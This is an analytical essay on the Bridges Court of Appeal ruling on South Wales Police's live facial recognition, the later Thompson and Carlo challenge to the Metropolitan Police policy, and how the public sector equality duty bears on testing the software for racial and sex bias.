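# R (Bridges) v South Wales Police: what legal scholars and policy bodies say it settled and left open

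## The case and what the Court of Appeal decided

On 11 August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (*Bridges*), three Court of Appeal judges held unanimously that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. This software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with images of people the police are looking for. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought the claim with the support of the campaign group Liberty. When the case began, the barristers on both sides told the court that it was the first anywhere to consider the technology. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called the appeal the first successful legal challenge to it.

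### How live facial recognition works

Before a deployment, the police compile a watchlist of images of people they want to find. Software converts each image into a template, a set of numerical values for the features of the face. Cameras on a van or a pole then film everyone who passes. The software isolates each face, makes a template of it and compares it with the watchlist templates. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert.

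The threshold is a compromise, because a low one produces many false alerts and a high one misses people who are on the list. According to the High Court's earlier judgment in the case, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the manufacturer usually suggests a value, commonly one that gives a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. Most systems let the user change the value.

When the system raises an alert, a police officer compares the two pictures before anyone is stopped. If they seem to show different people, nothing more happens. If the officer thinks they match, colleagues nearby may approach the person, ask questions and, where the law allows, search or arrest them. When a passer-by matches nobody, the system deletes the image and the template almost instantly, and no officer sees them. However, South Wales Police kept the ordinary CCTV footage, which still showed passers-by's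 faces, for 31 days.

### The South Wales trial

South Wales Police led the testing of facial recognition for British policing, with grants from the Home Secretary and software called NeoFace Watch, which the force licensed from the company NEC. It deployed the live system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at rugby internationals, pop concerts, an Elvis Presley festival and the 2017 Champions League final. (The force also ran a second system, which searches some 500,000 custody photographs for unknown suspects after a crime. Bridges did not challenge that one.)

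The live system may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Almost all belonged to people of no interest to the police. The force did not routinely count scans, so the total is an estimate, and it may include the same person more than once. About 21,500 of the scans took place at a single rugby match in November 2017, and about 44,500 at a weekend event in Swansea.

Watchlists usually held between 400 and 800 people, and the technical limit was 2,000 images. They drew mostly on custody photographs and covered people wanted on warrants, escaped prisoners, suspects, missing or vulnerable people, and people whose presence at a particular event worried the police. They could also include anyone "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes, a category that counted against the force on appeal. The High Court noted that there was no minimum level of seriousness for a suspect's offence.

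The force credited the trial with 37 arrests or other disposals of people it had not managed to find by existing methods. A police officer who reviewed the deployments from after the Champions League final to June 2018 counted 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208, roughly seven in ten, were false. An operator checks each alert before anyone is stopped, so this is not the rate of wrongful stops, but it does show that operators had many false alerts to screen out.

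Bridges complained about two days. On 21 December 2017 the police parked a marked van on Queen Street, a shopping street in central Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. They used three watchlists: one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants, and 536 suspects, in effect every suspect in the force's area. The total of 919 people was above the usual range of 400 to 800. The system produced ten possible matches. Two were false, and the eight true ones led to two arrests. The London Economic reported that Bridges was out Christmas shopping. He said he was six to ten feet from the van and had seen no sign or other warning until he was already close to it.

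The second day was 27 March 2018, when an arms fair took place at the city's Motorpoint Arena. Protesters had caused criminal damage at the event in earlier years, and there had been two hoax bomb calls. The police trained the cameras on the entrance, and Bridges was at a protest outside. The watchlists held 347 people wanted on warrants, 161 suspects and people arrested at the previous year's fair. The system correctly matched one woman, who had a suspended sentence for a false bomb report at that fair, and produced no false alerts. Officers told their commander about the match, but he or she took no further action, and the police arrested nobody.

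Nobody can establish whether the cameras recorded Bridges on either day, because the footage no longer existed when he filed his claim in October 2018. He was never on a watchlist. South Wales Police accepted, for pragmatic reasons, that the system had recorded his image, so the courts could decide the legal questions.

### The claim and the 2019 judgment

Bridges sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Liberty's lawyers represented him against the Chief Constable of South Wales. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for policing nationally, joined as an interested party and opposed the claim. Two regulators intervened. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, agreed with Bridges on the main point, that the rules governing the technology were inadequate. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who promotes a government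 code of practice on surveillance cameras, defended the use of local police policies as part of the legal framework. The Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales also made written submissions on appeal. The parties cooperated unusually closely because they wanted guidance from the courts before other forces adopted the technology.

Bridges relied on three bodies of law. The first was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with that right by a public authority must be "in accordance with the law", meaning that it rests on accessible, foreseeable rules that guard against arbitrary decisions. It must also be proportionate, meaning that its aim justifies it and that it strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. The other two were data protection legislation and the public sector equality duty in section 149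 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality.

In September 2019 a Divisional Court, which is a High Court bench of two or more judges, dismissed the claim on all grounds. It found that the police had a common law power to use the cameras, which Bridges no longer disputed on appeal. It also found that the Data Protection Act 2018, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice and the force's own policies together provided a sufficient legal framework. It thought that the two deployments were proportionate and that the force's paperwork on data protection and equality was adequate, with one reservation described below.

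The High Court nonetheless decided several points in Bridges's favour. It held that capturing and processing biometric data "even momentarily" interferes with private life, rejecting South Wales Police's argument that scanning a face in a public street and discarding the data at once does not. It also held that the system processed the personal data of every passer-by, not only of people on the watchlist, because a face template singles one person out from all others. It classed this as "sensitive processing", for which the 2018 Act sets stricter conditions. None of the grounds of appeal challenged these findings.

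### The five grounds of appeal

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interference with private life was not in accordance with the law | Succeeded |
| 2 | The Divisional Court had misjudged proportionality | Failed |
| 3 | The data protection impact assessment did not meet section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Succeeded |
| 4 | The Divisional Court should have ruled on whether the force had an "appropriate policy document" under section 42 of that Act | Failed |
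| 5 | The force had not complied with the public sector equality duty | Succeeded |

The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal on three of the five grounds, as reported in its *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020) and in *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a barristers' note from Deka Chambers.

Ground 1 succeeded because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Ground 5 succeeded because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not need to decide ground 2 because they had already found the interference unlawful, but they agreed with the Divisional Court that the potential benefits outweighed the negligible effect on Bridges.

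Ground 3 succeeded because ground 1 had. Section 64 requires a public body to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out safeguards for the data and measures to deal with those risks. South Wales Police had written one, and the Court of Appeal thought some of the criticism of it unjustified, because it discussed Article 8 and made clear that the cameras would scan large numbers of the public. But the force had reasoned that it would comply with Article 8 so long as it used the system as described, and the judges had already found under ground 1 that it was in breach. The assessment had therefore missed the risks that came from officers' excessive discretion and offered no measures against them, which the judges called an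 "inevitable consequence" of their earlier finding.

The ruling on ground 3 gives little guidance on how thorough an impact assessment has to be. The Information Commissioner had complained that the police's assessment ignored racial and gender bias and the position of innocent people whom the system wrongly flags. Bridges' lawyers had complained that it did not address freedom of expression and assembly. The judges held that these criticisms fell outside the ground as drafted and did not rule on them.

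The reservation in the 2019 judgment concerned ground 4. Under the 2018 Act, the police may carry out sensitive processing without consent only if it is strictly necessary for law enforcement, it meets one of a list of further conditions, and the force has an appropriate policy document explaining how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data. The Divisional Court found the force's document brief and short on detail, doubted whether it was adequate, and left the force to improve it once the Information Commissioner had issued guidance. Bridges argued that the court should have decided whether the document was adequate. The Court of Appeal saw nothing wrong with waiting, so ground 4 failed without either court approving the original document. Both deployments took place before the Act came into force in May 2018, so the document mattered only for future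 use. The Commissioner thought it just about sufficient, and the force rewrote it after she published guidance in November 2019.

The court also declined to consider a larger data protection argument from the Information Commissioner, who argued that the processing was neither "based on law" nor "strictly necessary", both of which the 2018 Act requires. The judges declined because the argument came from an intervener and went beyond the ground Bridges had raised.

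The only remedy was a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position. Bridges had originally sought damages too, but both sides later agreed that a declaration was enough. They disagreed on its terms, and the court adopted the police's version, which it considered more accurate. The declaration covers both days in Cardiff and the force's continuing use of the system, but on the impact assessment it covers only the continuing use. It did not forbid the force from using live facial recognition again. South Wales Police chose not to appeal.

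### What was not before the court

The judges decided a narrower case than many summaries suggest. South Wales Police had used its cameras openly, with notices on the vans and announcements on social media, and everyone agreed that covert use would fall under a different statute, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. The judges also did not consider use on a national scale. Bridges' barrister asked them to imagine the country's CCTV network linked to the software, so that the police could track a person's movements, but they declined to rule on hypothetical cases. Tomlinson saw an obvious difficulty in that approach, because a surveillance technology that barely affects any one person may greatly affect a whole population. He expected the issue to come up again.

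On discrimination, Bridges argued only that the force had failed to investigate whether the software put women or people from ethnic minorities at a disadvantage. He did not allege that it did, so he made no claim of indirect discrimination, which occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without justification. The judges noted that they had no clear evidence of bias in this product. Bridges had also dropped an early claim about freedom of expression and assembly, so the judgment does not rule on the rights of protesters, although one of the two deployments took place at a protest.

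Liberty (2020) announced a "ground-breaking" victory and called on the government to ban facial recognition technology, while the barristers at Deka Chambers called the victory narrow. The government has not banned the technology, and in November 2026 the Home Office promised new laws and an independent watchdog (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). The next day Avon and Somerset Police (2026) announced plans for a first deployment in Bath, with equipment and expertise from South Wales Police.

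Readers of the judgment disagree about whether a police force's own published policies are enough law for a technology like live facial recognition, or whether Parliament has to legislate. They also disagree about how much testing for bias the equality duty requires, and about whether *Bridges* restrained live facial recognition or made it legitimate.

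## Whether published police policies are enough law for a new technology

No statute dealt specifically with live facial recognition when South Wales Police used it. Ground 1 of the appeal was about whether general legislation, a national code and the force's own policies together amounted to "law" under Article 8(2).

### The test and the spectrum

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, Etherton, Sharp and Singh (2020) took the test for interferences with private life from earlier cases, and the parties agreed on it. An interference must have some basis in domestic law, and the rules must be accessible and foreseeable. Officials may have discretion, but not so much that the scope of the power depends in practice on "the will of those who apply it". The rules need not be statutory, provided they sit within a legal framework and somebody can enforce them. They also need not settle every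 question in advance.

The High Court made some allowance because the system was on trial and the force might improve its policies as it went along. The appeal judges made none, saying that an interference either is or is not in accordance with the law, however new the technology is.

Counsel for South Wales Police proposed what he called a "relativist" approach, under which more intrusive police acts need more precise and specific law. Bridges' counsel and the court both accepted it. The parties still disagreed about how intrusive live facial recognition is, and each favoured a different precedent.

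Bridges relied on *S v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the blanket retention of fingerprints and DNA from people who had not been convicted. South Wales Police relied on *Catt*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision about a man who had attended peace demonstrations since 1948. Police had recorded his presence at protests on an "extremism database". The Supreme Court held that common law powers, data protection legislation and a code of practice gave the police a sufficient legal basis for doing so.

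The judges placed live facial recognition somewhere between the two. The technology was new, and it automatically processed the images of large numbers of people, almost all of no interest to the police. The data was also legally "sensitive", unlike an ordinary photograph. But the police used the cameras openly and obtained the data without anything as intrusive as bugging or taking a DNA sample.

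This spectrum is only a loose guide. In *S*, the European judges did not decide whether the retention was in accordance with the law, because they found it disproportionate. They did the same when *Catt* reached them in 2019. A police force can infer that its rules on facial recognition must be tighter than those for a file of written reports, but not how much tighter.

The Information Commissioner compared the case with the EU Court of Justice's stricter ruling in *Tele2* and *Watson* on the mass retention of communications data. It required a court or independent body to approve access to the data in advance, except in urgent cases. The appeal judges distinguished the ruling because it applied EU law, dealt with covert surveillance and was mainly about proportionality. If they had followed it, a force might have needed outside approval, and could not have met that requirement by rewriting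 its own policies.

### The missing rules on who and where

Data protection legislation and the force's policies required, in substance, only that the police have a proper law enforcement purpose and that using the cameras be necessary for it. This left officers too much discretion over who could be put on a watchlist and where the cameras could be used, which the judges called the "who question" and the "where question".

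The force's privacy impact assessment did not clearly limit who could be put on a watchlist. It listed people suspected of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges regarded the first three categories as objective. The fourth could cover anyone of interest to the police, so the only limit was an officer's own view of who was of interest. A later document, the data protection impact assessment, omitted the intelligence category. The force's operating procedure required officers to consider the size of the list, the quality and source of each image and the reason for including it, but did not specify who was eligible.

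There was even less guidance on where the police could use the system. Counsel could point to little more than a statement that the force had deployed it at "all event types", from concerts and sports matches to indoor arenas. That statement described past deployments without limiting future ones. A commander of a certain rank normally had to approve each deployment but had no criteria to apply.

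The judges thought a good answer to the who question might also answer the where question, since the police will often, perhaps always, choose places where they have reason to expect people on the list. They noted that the documents did not, for example, require the police to have reasonable grounds for that expectation. They did not say that every policy must include this requirement, and they declined to design a policy for the police.

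They were firmer about the almost instant deletion of data on passers-by who matched nobody, which they called "crucial". They wanted the rules to require it, because the existing documents only described it.

### Policies or Parliament

The Court of Appeal accepted that a force's own policies can count as law if the force publishes them. It drew on *Munjaz v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights had accepted a high-security hospital's own policy on secluding patients. It added that the Surveillance Camera Code, which the Home Secretary issues with Parliament's approval, could set requirements for watchlists and for what local policies say about location. The court said that consistency between forces might be prudent, but that whether to have national rules was not for it to decide.

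There is a good case for accepting published police policies as enough. Article 8(2) protects people from arbitrary power, and a clear, published rule can do that whoever wrote it. In *Catt*, Lord Sumption thought it impossible to codify every situation in which the police might handle personal information, and thought it enough for the law to set principles that people could apply predictably. A statute can also fail to prevent arbitrary policing. Parliament enacted the stop and search power in the Terrorism Act 2000, but in *Gillan v United Kingdom* the European Court of Human Rights found that it still let officers act on a hunch.

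In *Automated facial recognition and policing*, the legal scholars Purshouse and Campbell (2022) wrote that South Wales Police might only need to narrow its own criteria for who could be put on a watchlist and where the technology could be used to satisfy this part of Article 8(2). They expected police use to continue with only "minor, piecemeal amendment" to the legal framework. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 provided a statutory scheme for DNA and fingerprints, but not for facial images. In their view, the courts were turning human rights protection into a "tick-box exercise" and closing off a political debate about whether the police should have this technology at all.

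The two sides read the judgment in much the same way but disagree about whether the requirement of law is meant only to stop officers from acting on whim, or also to ensure that elected representatives have agreed to a new form of surveillance. A police policy can serve the first purpose but not the second, however well drafted. *Bridges* deals only with the first, and it leaves a force free to widen its criteria later, so long as they remain published and clear.

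### The Metropolitan Police rewrites its rules

*Thompson and Carlo*, decided in April 2026, showed how far a force could rely on a rewritten policy. Metropolitan Police (the Met) officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him with his brother. They questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had stayed away from a protest because of the cameras. Dan Squires, who had represented Bridges, represented them both.

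In March 2024, two months before the claim began, the Met decided to review its rules. It later accepted that parts of them were unclear and might look more permissive than it intended, and it published a new policy that September. Big Brother Watch credits the legal action with driving change and says the new policy removed broad watchlist categories for victims, people at risk of harm and associates of people on a list. But the Met had already decided on a review, so the claim can be only part of the reason for the changes. Victims of serious crime and vulnerable people can also still be put on a watchlist if the police have specific intelligence about where they are.

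The policy permits live facial recognition in three "use cases" only.

| Use case | Where cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | A crime hotspot, a place where missing people are likely to be, or access routes within about 300 metres | At crime hotspots, suspects in the types of offence common there, suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts and people under certain orders or restrictions; at missing person hotspots, all missing people the Met is looking for |
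| B: protective security | In or near critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat | Nine categories, including people with terrorism convictions and suspects in serious crime |
| C: specific intelligence | A place where intelligence suggests that an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, certain supervised offenders, and missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime |

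The argument in court was about crime hotspots. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days with a crime, then adjusts the score for neighbouring hexagons. A hotspot is an area in the top quarter of its local command area for crime, or for how fast crime is rising. Because the comparison is local, about a quarter of every command area can qualify, even if that command area is safe by London standards.

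Squires objected that the police could also identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which he considered too subjective. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, disagreed. They took the phrase to mean the Met's collective knowledge of policing London and noted that the experience had to indicate an area in the top quarter. That is a firmer standard than "where intelligence is required". However, the policy joins crime data, intelligence and experience with "and/or", so on its face experience alone could be enough. The judges also did not think the public was entitled to a breakdown of how officers use their experience.

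### How much of London qualifies

The claimants' expert, the UCL professor Martin Utley, first estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of the Met's area. The Met objected that he had counted private property and the Thames. It said hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where officers could place a camera covered 7.6%. Utley then confined his analysis to roads and paths and got 62%. The 7.6% and 62% figures are hard to compare, because the Met gave usable space as a share of all London, while Utley seems to have measured a share of its roads.

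The judges refused to admit Utley's reports and thought the percentages proved nothing anyway, since how much of a city a policy covers does not settle whether it is lawful. The choice of the top quarter over, say, the top tenth was a policy decision that the claimants had not challenged. The judges also rejected the argument that the police could choose any crowded place they liked, because the Met had shown that some hotspots are fairly quiet and that busy places such as Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern do not qualify.

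In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal had complained of "too much discretion". Holgate and Farbey held that broad discretion alone does not make a policy unlawful, and that the test is whether the rules prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions based on whim, caprice or malice. On their reading of *Bridges*, how much discretion is too much is mainly a question of proportionality, which the claimants had chosen not to argue. The earlier principles support that reading, but it makes a broad policy hard to challenge as arbitrary if a force has written it carefully.

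Squires mainly argued that a hotspot deployment need have no connection with the people on the watchlist. Somebody who lived and offended in south-west London could be on a watchlist used in the north-east. The judges found a partial link, because one category consists of people sought by the local command for the types of offence common in the hotspot. The Met's counsel conceded that three other categories have no link to the location: suspects in serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and certain offenders under public protection arrangements. The judges relied on the rest of the policy for these categories, above all the requirement that a senior officer refuse any disproportionate deployment. They observed that neither court in *Bridges* had thought the police needed reason to expect a listed person at the scene.

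They added that once a watchlist can locate some people, further names make no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. Test results quoted elsewhere in the judgment suggest otherwise, as the rate of false matches in trials by the National Physical Laboratory was 0.002% with 1,000 people on the watchlist and 0.017% with 10,000. The practical effect may be small, because the Met has raised its matching threshold since then and recorded only 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. But its watchlists averaged 15,537 people across 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, compared with the 400 to 800 usual in South Wales.

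Those 130 deployments scanned about 1.7 million faces. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the statutory equality regulator, argued that the court should reassess how intrusive the technology had become. The judges saw no significant change since *Bridges*. They also cited the Court of Appeal's remark on proportionality that a negligible effect on one person does not carry more weight because others are affected too. But on ground 1 the Court of Appeal had treated the large number of people scanned as a reason to require more precise rules. The judges in *Thompson and Carlo* gave that reason less weight than the court in *Bridges* did.

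The judges still had solid grounds for distinguishing the two cases. South Wales Police had an open-ended watchlist category and no criteria for where to deploy. The Met had rules on both, a chain of command, a written application for each deployment and a structured assessment of its effect on people's rights. Squires did not name a specific missing safeguard. Purshouse and Campbell were right that a force could fix the defect without Parliament, although the fix required much more than a minor amendment.

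### A narrow challenge

Lawyers who have commented on the decision differ over how much it settles. Hannah Slarks, in Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers 11KBW, points out that the Met had the advantage of drafting its policies after the *Bridges* judgment. She concludes that public bodies can defend their decisions most easily when they have detailed policies written with close attention to the law. Two members of her chambers, Anya Proops and Raphael Hogarth, acted for the Met.

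William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, thinks the claimants framed their case too narrowly. They did not ask the court to decide whether the Met's use of the technology was necessary, and they barely developed their discrimination argument or relied on the equality duty. They did present evidence that the Met had used identical watchlists in different places, which would conflict with the claim that officers compile each list for its deployment. The judges accepted that this might have happened but said it concerned how the Met applied its policy, which the claimants had not challenged. Page concludes that the legality of the policy rests on an incomplete analysis. That is fair, though the gaps come largely from what the claimants chose to argue.

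Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for it on the day of the judgment. When Page wrote in May 2026, Thompson still only intended to appeal.

### Fixed cameras

In *Bridges*, Squires raised the prospect of a linked national CCTV network and quoted Lord Kerr who, dissenting in an earlier case, had written that judges should assess a power by its potential reach, not its actual use. The Court of Appeal preferred to examine the interference in the case before it.

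By 2026 the Met had installed a permanent camera system in part of Croydon, in south London, so part of the question was no longer hypothetical. Holgate and Farbey still declined to consider where permanent cameras might lead, or whether the police might link the software to CCTV, because that "would involve speculation". This restraint made more sense in *Bridges*, which centred on two days in Cardiff. Thompson and Carlo were challenging a whole policy, and a court judging a policy has to consider what it allows.

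According to Page, the policy is mainly about mobile deployments, and the Met will have to amend it as permanent cameras spread. Under the reasoning in both cases, the Met can write that amendment itself, and the courts will examine it only if someone brings another claim.

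## What the equality duty requires by way of testing for bias

Under Ground 5, Bridges argued that facial recognition programs can wrongly identify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others, and that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty by never finding out whether theirs did.

### Why a lack of evidence was no defence

In 2019 the Divisional Court thought this complaint had "an air of unreality". Bridges' expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had explained that a system can become biased if the images used to train it are unbalanced. But he had not seen the training data for NeoFace Watch and could not say whether the product was biased. The court concluded that the force had no particular reason to suspect a problem when the trial began in April 2017, and still had none in 2019.

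The Court of Appeal accepted that nobody had shown bias in the facial recognition software, but said that to rely on this was "to put the cart before the horse". The duty exists so that a public authority does not overlook information it ought to consider, and the authority must take reasonable steps to get any such information it lacks. The judges traced the duty to the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager, which found in 1999 that there was institutional racism in the police. Parliament responded by requiring public bodies to look for discriminatory effects in advance, without waiting for a victim to prove fault.

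The judges added that the duty depends on context and "does not require the impossible". As on ground 1, they made no allowance for the system still being trialled. They thought a trial was, if anything, when an authority most needs to gather this kind of information.

### How the force defended itself

South Wales Police pointed out that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, and that criminal courts warn juries how easily witnesses misidentify strangers. More importantly, checking individual matches does not show the force whether its software is biased.

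The force also relied on a review in which an officer, Dominic Edgell, broke down 290 alerts from the trial by sex and ethnicity. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66%). Of the 102 for women, 84 were false (82%), many of them because the software easily confused two women on the watchlist with other people. About 98% of both the true and the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European". Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

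His figures could not support that conclusion, because he did not know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. If half the faces scanned were women's, men had the higher rate of false alerts per face, with 124 false alerts to the women's 84. If only a third were women's, the women's rate was about 35% higher than the men's. The same problem applies to ethnicity. The force could not supply the missing figures, because it deleted the data of people who matched nobody. The judges accepted this difficulty but said the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested". They also noted that Edgell was not a technical expert.

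The force produced a statement from Paul Roberts, a manager at the software's supplier. He said the training images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but their exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this was too little to rule out bias. The judges did not decide who was right. They said the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but the police could not delegate their duty to it. They also noted that the force had obtained the statement only because Bridges had sued.

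### Who has to find out

Maxwell and the legal scholar Joe Tomlinson (2020) give the strongest reading of this part of the judgment in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*. They argue that people affected by an algorithm rarely have its code, its training data or the money for an expert, so bias would go uninvestigated if they had to prove it first. On their reading, *Bridges* requires government to do the testing wherever there is a credible risk of discrimination. In a summary for the Public Law Project, *Governments cannot ignore risk of algorithmic discrimination* (2020), they added that public bodies cannot escape the duty by choosing not to gather evidence or by relying on a manufacturer's broad assurances.

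They also think the court was unusually strict. Judges normally let a public body decide how far to investigate, and intervene only if its choice was unreasonable. In *Bridges* the court asked whether the police had done "all that they reasonably could", and examined the quality of the evidence and who had produced it.

Maxwell and Tomlinson see the same trend abroad. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged psychological tests the prison service used to predict reoffending. Researchers had developed the tests mainly on non-Indigenous people, and nobody had checked whether the tests worked for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held that long-standing concerns about cultural bias were reason enough to require the government to check. In the Netherlands, the Hague District Court ruled against SyRI, a system for detecting benefits fraud. The government would not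 disclose how SyRI worked, so the judges could not tell whether it discriminated, and they counted that uncertainty against the government.

The comparison is fair on who bears the consequences of not knowing. However, the Canadian case was decided on a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information about prisoners, and the Dutch one on privacy, with discrimination as one factor among several. Neither case helps much in deciding how thorough a test the British duty requires. *Bridges* does not reverse the burden of proof in a discrimination claim.

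Official bodies have read the judgment in much the same way. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, wrote in *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) of an "increasing consensus" that public bodies must test their algorithms for discrimination, and warned that they would have to choose between inconsistent definitions of fairness. Ali-Adib (2025), a solicitor at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told discrimination lawyers in *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* that an authority cannot rely on a lack of evidence and that the duty is no less stringent for a trial deployment. But she added that cases about AI are rare in Britain, partly because they are expensive and may need specialist witnesses. A duty to test is therefore hard for the public to enforce.

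### What counts as an adequate test

The Justice Gap's *Automatic facial recognition secures a victory in all but name* called the equality finding a matter of "form over substance", since the court found no actual discrimination, and predicted that forces would promise to think about bias and then carry on. It wrongly described the breach as a gap in the force's impact assessments. Bridges' barrister did not press his criticism of the 2017 equality assessment, and the judges objected to the force's failure to investigate. But the article's broader point is sound, because the duty governs how an authority reaches a decision. Once the authority has rigorously considered the effects on equality, it decides how much weight to give them. A force can therefore test its software, record a disparity and keep using the software without breaching this duty. It might still face a claim of indirect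 discrimination, for which its own test results could be evidence.

The judges said that a force must satisfy itself that its software has no "unacceptable bias", but they did not say how large a disparity would be unacceptable or how to measure it. A tester can count how often the system wrongly flags passers-by, or how often it recognises people who really are on the watchlist, and a group may do well on one measure and badly on the other. A force may test the software itself or have someone else verify it independently. The judges found Edgell unqualified to do so but did not otherwise say who is competent. They called the duty a continuing one without saying how often to repeat a test, although Roberts had told them that the supplier usually released a new version of the algorithm every year. *Thompson and Carlo* did not settle these questions, because the claimants made no equality duty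 claim.

### The 2023 study and the match threshold

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police commissioned the missing test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, avoided the problem that Edgell could not solve by using volunteers whose sex, age and ethnicity he knew. In July and August 2022 they walked repeatedly past police cameras at five deployments in London and Cardiff, wearing barcoded badges so that staff could log each pass. The laboratory replayed the video against a test watchlist of about 178,000 custody images, with equal numbers in each demographic group. It made the watchlist far larger than any the police used so that the test would produce enough errors to study.

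At the software's default threshold of 0.60, the system recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. The rate was 91% for Asian, 89% for white and 86% for Black volunteers, differences small enough to be due to chance. Black women had the lowest rate, at 83% compared with 90% for everyone else, and that gap narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Mansfield judged the software equitable by sex and ethnicity at this threshold and advised the police not to go below it.

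Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 shows the reason for that advice. The number of volunteers in each group comes from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which reused the same footage.

| Threshold | Correct recognition rate | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
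|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 of 98 (2%) | 4 of 111 (4%) | 0 of 168 (0%) |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 of 98 (8%) | 22 of 111 (20%) | 3 of 168 (2%) |

(The 85% in the first row is lower than the headline 89% because the laboratory later adjusted how the software detected faces.)

Lowering the threshold raises the number of Black volunteers falsely matched from four to 22, and the gap between Black and white volunteers from about 4 percentage points to 18. Mansfield expected far fewer errors on a realistic watchlist of 10,000 images, with an overall false alert rate of about 0.014% at the higher threshold and 0.065% at the lower one. A shorter list reduces the number of people affected, but does not by itself spread the errors more evenly between groups.

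The table also shows that four of the six people falsely matched at 0.60 were Black, but six people are too few to tell a pattern from chance. The study shows that errors are rare at that setting, but it does not show that they fall equally on every group. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" which the police could reduce by changing the settings. The results at lower thresholds support the claim about race but not the one about sex, since the software falsely matched 16 women and 17 men at 0.56.

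### Essex Police

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024 with different software, made by the Israeli company Corsight. In 2025 Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported on the force's equality assessment, which Big Brother Watch had obtained. The force had promised a threshold of at least 0.6 because the National Physical Laboratory had found this equitable, but the laboratory had tested NEC's software, not Corsight's. Each algorithm produces its own scores, so a threshold that is safe for one cannot be assumed to be safe for another.

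The force had also repeated Corsight's claim that its algorithm had the lowest bias of any tested by the US standards institute NIST. Computer Weekly could not find the figure behind this claim in NIST's published data, where at least 21 algorithms did better on one measure of bias. NIST confirmed that the figure came from comparing one face with another, whereas the police compare each face with a whole watchlist. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, called the assessment "clearly inadequate". Essex Police replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that it was working with the University of Cambridge on its own tests. Its reliance on the contract is hard to reconcile with *Bridges*, because a contract with a supplier does not discharge the force's own duty.

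In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system recognised about half of those on the watchlist and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It wrongly identified only six people, but four of them were Black, though about a quarter of the sample was Black. Chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

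The dispute in *Bridges* was about innocent people whom the software mistakes for suspects. The main Cambridge finding was that, among people who really are on a watchlist, Black suspects were more likely to be caught than white ones. The judges did not say whether that kind of disparity counts as unacceptable bias.

The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 report, the newest test of British police software that we found, had more reassuring results at 55, the threshold Essex used on Corsight's scale. The system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, but the laboratory did not find the variation between groups statistically significant. Only three volunteers triggered false alerts. But at thresholds of 50 and below, the differences in false alerts between groups were statistically significant. At 45, with a test watchlist of 180,000 images, the false alert rate was 3.52% for Black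 volunteers and 0.12% for white volunteers.

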